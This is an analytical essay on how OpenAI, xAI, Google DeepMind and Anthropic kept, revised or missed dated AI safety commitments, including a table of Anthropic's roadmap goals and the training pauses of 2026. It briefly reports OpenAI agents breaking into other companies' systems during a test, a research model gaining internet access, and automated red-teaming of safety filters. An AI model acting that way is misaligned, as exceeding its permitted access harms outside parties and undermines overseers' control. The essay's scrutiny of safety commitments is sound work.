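A company cannot be called late on a promise that has no due date, and the White House had set up no way to track progress. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they have done on each commitment, for example six months after making it. The deadline would then apply to the report, which a company fully controls, rather than to the result.

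### OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both resigned in May 2024, ten months into the four years, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work among other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team's share had never come close to 20 per cent.

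The promise also covered a fixed amount of computing power, not a share of whatever OpenAI later bought, so it was looser than it sounded. If the company's total had grown fivefold in two years, the full allocation would have come to 4 per cent of it. OpenAI also gave no schedule for handing over the computing power, so nobody could identify a month in which it broke the promise. The four years end in July 2027. OpenAI continues to do alignment research, but it closed the team without saying what had happened to the goal, and the outcome will probably go unreported, as it has for other targets.

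xAI published its draft framework at the time of the Paris summit and said that a final version would follow within three months. The date passed in May 2025 with no final version, and campaigners noticed within days. xAI published it in August, about three months late.

The content had changed more than the date. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, which Stelling and colleagues note were missing from the final version. In July, between the two versions, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The draft had also committed xAI to having outside experts test its safeguards, but in the final version the company said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. xAI gave no clear reasons for the changes. The delay was easy to see, but it took a line-by-line comparison to see that the document was weaker.

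Google DeepMind said in May 2024 that it aimed to have its new framework fully in force by early 2025. In February 2025 it published a second version and said it had already built the framework into its reviews of models such as Gemini 2.0, so by its own account it was on time. But the company had not set an exact date or said what would count as full implementation, so outsiders could not have proved that it was late. That spring it took weeks to publish a safety report on its flagship model, and the first attempt was light on details, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

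DeepMind published a third version of its framework in September 2025. The second version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of when AI research by AI becomes dangerous. The third removed that figure and replaced the names of three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". However, Stelling and colleagues found that DeepMind was the only one of the 12 companies to cover all four main kinds of risk they looked for.

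### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic has the longest record, because it published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Most of the policy tied sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to what models could do. For example, if a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have the ASL-3 safeguards in place. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

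In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, a due date that would move with its progress. It dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before it reached ASL-3 with the release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. It said that dangerous abilities do not come in neat groups, so defining each level in advance would add complexity for little benefit. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds at each upgrade.

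Obsolete reported the change on the day of the release. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024, but the company's own list of changes dates the decision to March 2025. After publication, Anthropic added, correctly, that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. The original promise had also covered the early-warning tests that would show a model approaching those thresholds.

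The other change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before ASL-3 took effect. ASL-3 required Anthropic to protect its model weights against most thieves. The only insiders it had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that tricking the model into misbehaving was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that few employees could have stolen the model anyway.

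That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on anything Anthropic learned in May 2025. The company could have made it a year earlier, and making it in the last week raises the suspicion that the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic published both changes before the stricter rules began, which is better than admitting failure on the day they took effect, but its own board approved the changes and no outsider had a say.

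Time reported, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents, that an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic's website still listed only four directors, and the company had not answered Obsolete's question about this when Obsolete published its article.

### Version 3

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause whenever it could not keep risks at an acceptable level. Most of the stricter safeguards for future models became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not promise to follow alone. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards already in place and added regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it described as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

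Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in the announcement. Tests had not clearly shown when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either, and stronger models were released before such a trial finished. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards at higher levels also looked impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic added that if careful companies stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

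These reasons are only partly new. Anthropic says that in 2023 it already expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible without government help. It had hoped that by the time those safeguards were needed, the evidence of danger would be clear and governments would act on it, but it has since learned that neither happened.

The old policy already had an exception for rivals, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe. From 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company did not use this exception because doing so would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. The paper also reports the company's view that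 the old rules discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could have forced a pause.

Williams and Freund, who write for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, were at first somewhat negative about version 3 of Anthropic's policy but later came to favour it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they thought a pause would have been a convincing signal that the danger was real, which a Risk Report is not, and that other companies might weaken their own frameworks without adding any reports. They would also have liked Anthropic to promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its dated goals.

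The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks the safety levels were meant to bind the company, so that it would either do an expensive thing it had promised or admit that it had not. Under version 3, Anthropic must make a strong argument that a model is safe, but Anthropic decides what counts as strong, and nothing in the policy automatically stops a release.

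Mowshowitz also found a gap in the remaining triggers. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot yet show that they are safe, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards and it lags behind them. It makes no such promise for the case he considers most likely, in which a strong competitor has weaker safeguards. In April, Anthropic made a small change in response, adding that it would also strongly consider a pause in other circumstances.

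Anthropic has the stronger argument about state-level security, which no company could have delivered on schedule. But it could have kept the pause commitment for dangers within its control, such as releasing a model before its own safety tests were complete. Instead, it made all the stronger promises conditional on what other companies do.

### Anthropic's log of dated goals

Anthropic publishes each change to the roadmap with a date and keeps the old wording in *Previous goals*. The table lists every goal with its original due date and its status in late November 2026.

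| Goal | Set | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three experimental security projects | February | 1 April 2026 | Met; logged on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on rules for keeping customer data | February | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | February | 1 July 2026 | Met; logged on 8 July |
| Check that training follows Claude's constitution, the document on how its models should behave | February | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
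| Find ways round its own safeguards at least as well as outside testers do | February | 1 January 2027 | Met early, on 6 October |
| Investigate cyberattacks automatically | February | 1 January 2027 | Pending |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | February | 1 January 2027 | Pending |
| Strengthen security across the company | February | 1 July 2027 | Pending; widened in October |
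| Plan a model research environment under extreme security | April | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then declared broadly met |
| Build a prototype that ties outputs to a particular model | April | 30 September 2026 | Declared broadly met |
| Propose how governments can support evaluators inside companies | October | 15 December 2026 | Pending |
| Propose ways for governments to control the pace of AI, or explain why not | October | 15 January 2027 | Pending |

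Anthropic has closed seven of the 12 goals. It counts four as met and two as broadly met, and it retired one. No goal has disappeared without notice, as climate targets did at nearly a third of the firms that set them.

The security plan is an example of an ordinary postponement. On 5 May, ten days before the plan was due, Anthropic moved the date by four and a half months so that the people working on it could make basic security improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated computer networks were practical within a year or two. By the end of September it had an inventory of the controls it would need, and had gone further than planned by building test environments. But it had given little attention to physical security, which was part of the wider project. Anthropic itself chose the word "broadly" to describe this result, and the word is fair.

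Anthropic says it "broadly achieved" the other September goal "in full", which is hard to interpret. It had set out to build "provable inference", a way to prove that an output came from a particular set of model weights. It built a prototype that checks this and now calls the work "inference verification" because, it says, the old name implied a narrower method than it needs. The new name also describes a weaker goal, since a company can verify something to a high standard without proving it.

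The most convincing success is the goal for red-teaming, in which staff attack the company's own safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic had said in February that it would judge the result by comparing its findings with those of the outsiders it pays to find such flaws. It then tested an automated system on eight questions against three generations of its filters for biological weapons, and compared each result with the best human entry. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had weeks or months. It is less clear that the system matched the outsiders' collective ability, as Anthropic had promised, because the best single entry on each question does not reflect how many different weaknesses they found between them.

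The alignment goal, on following Claude's constitution, had the worst outcome. Anthropic reports that it kept its public constitution up to date, tested its models against it, and used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in its recent assessments. But it did not challenge its own safety arguments as extensively as it had intended. It also began regularly checking its training data against the constitution, but stopped because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. On 19 October, 18 days after the due date, it retired the goal "in its current form" while it considers which alignment goals would work best.

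Anthropic partly missed this goal as it was worded in February. It voluntarily published enough for readers to see that, and the empty results of the data checks are some new information, though checks that find nothing may still be worth keeping. The announcement came after the due date and did not use the word "missed". In its policy, Anthropic says it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it cannot carry them out. The retired goal tests that promise, since one part fell short for lack of work and another because the company judged it useless. Alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a dated goal.

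In July Anthropic had also changed the deadline for updating its public constitution. The company originally had 90 days from any relevant internal update, and now has 90 days from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. Anthropic recorded this as a clarification, although the 90 days now start later.

Anthropic's goal due on 15 December 2026 was still open in late November. It calls for a proposal on how governments can help independent evaluators get deeper access to AI companies, including who pays the evaluators and how they stay independent. Anthropic has complete control over whether it meets this goal, so a miss would be hard to explain. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) already lists evaluators of this kind among five principles for legislation, but that principle alone would fall well short of the detail the goal requires.

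### What a self-reported log can show

Because Anthropic keeps the old wording, anyone can compare what it promised with what it says it did. OpenAI's research intern goal had no such record, so readers had to piece together its changing description from interviews. Anthropic also uses its log to admit some shortfalls that outsiders could not have discovered. Its policy requires it to list any missed goals in its Risk Reports, so the next report should show whether it counts the retired alignment goal as missed.

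The archive also includes the company's own forecasts. Anthropic said it was highly confident of meeting both goals due in April, and it met them. It had moderate confidence in the red-teaming goal, which it met almost three months early. For the alignment tests, it had moderate confidence in the interpretability work and high confidence in the rest. By its own account, it delivered the interpretability work but fell short on challenging its arguments. These cases are too few to show whether the company's confidence is reliable, but a few years of such forecasts could.

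Readers cannot tell from the log whether the goals changed anything. Anthropic chose them to be "ambitious, yet achievable", and it might have written the April report or the policy proposals anyway. The policy goals are also measured by publications, which are easy to complete. Parts of the roadmap are secret to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the security goals are. Staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the full version and may notice things that the public cannot.

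Readers also cannot tell from a log alone whether its entries are true. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but that review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. The company must get a full outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that a reader would need. It must also arrange a review of all or part of a report whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, but that review may stay private.

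Anthropic has since gone further than its policy requires. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR staff have begun to receive employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, meant to verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which makes Accenture less obviously independent than a non-profit. No standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report.

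A missed goal probably carries no legal penalty. California can fine a company for violating its own safety framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties and says that its roadmap goals are not hard commitments. Penalizing companies for breaking their own commitments also gives them a reason to promise less.

### Triggers, dates and the pauses of 2026

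Triggers suit AI safety in principle, because nobody knows when a model will become dangerous. Anthropic says its ASL-3 trigger led it to develop better filters against questions about biological weapons. It switched them on when it could no longer rule out that a model needed them. A deadline set in 2023 would probably have come too early or too late.

But in every company framework, the company itself decides whether the condition has been met. Deciding that it has would burden the company, which therefore has reason to wait for more evidence or to change the condition. Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research shows how easily a company can change a condition. In February 2026 the threshold was the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. Since July, steady or slowing progress does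 not cross the threshold, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic argues that steady progress gives no reason to expect a sudden acceleration, and that the idea behind the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if progress doubles compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI doing AI research is plausibly a large part of the cause. This definition may soon matter, because METR found in November that progress at Anthropic had doubled in a year, mostly sustained by AI. That comes close to meeting the definition, although METR compared one year with the year before rather than with that earlier rate. Anthropic says version 3.4 was still its current policy on 2 December 2026, so the company still decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

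Dates are easier to check, as xAI's missed deadline shows, but they depend on a forecast of when the danger will come. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It therefore set several goals for 1 January 2027, and expects to have met most of its roadmap by the time such systems arrive. Its broadest security goal is not due until July 2027. If the systems do arrive in early 2027, that work will come late, and the roadmap has no provision for an earlier date if models improve faster than expected.

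The pauses of 2026 offer a more direct comparison. In July, after OpenAI agents broke into other companies' systems during a test, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). By autumn, two longer-planned measures and two more incidents had followed.

| Measure | What started it | What ends it |
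|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI ended it after 11 days, on 1 October |
| Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model | A decision in November, with no incident | A date: January 2027, at least six weeks later than planned |
| Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models | The same decision | Better filters against misuse |
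| Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research on AI capabilities at first | Each new frontier model | 14 days |

An incident triggered OpenAI's pause, so the company had a known problem to fix. But the pause came after the problem, so an incident is a poor trigger for dangers that must not occur even once. OpenAI said in November that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

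Anthropic delayed its training run unilaterally and before anything had gone wrong, nine months after saying that it could not promise to stop alone. This counts against the strongest form of Mowshowitz's warning, that a company without a pause commitment would not even consider pausing. But Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, whereas under its old policy a pause would have started when safeguards fell behind and lasted until they caught up, however much that cost. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue.

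The training pause would let Anthropic start training the new model in January even if its security work is unfinished, though "at least" leaves the company room to wait. The halt on releases should last until the filters are adequate, but Anthropic decides when they are, and it loses revenue every week that it says they are not. Outsiders can at least see whether a new model goes on sale, whereas only people inside the company know when a training run begins.

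The 14-day wait is a fixed period that starts with an event, and it leaves the least to judgment. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's records would need only two dates to check it, the day the model was ready and the day researchers first used it to improve other models. But two weeks may be far too short to find a subtle fault in a model, and Anthropic calls the rule an experiment that it can end.
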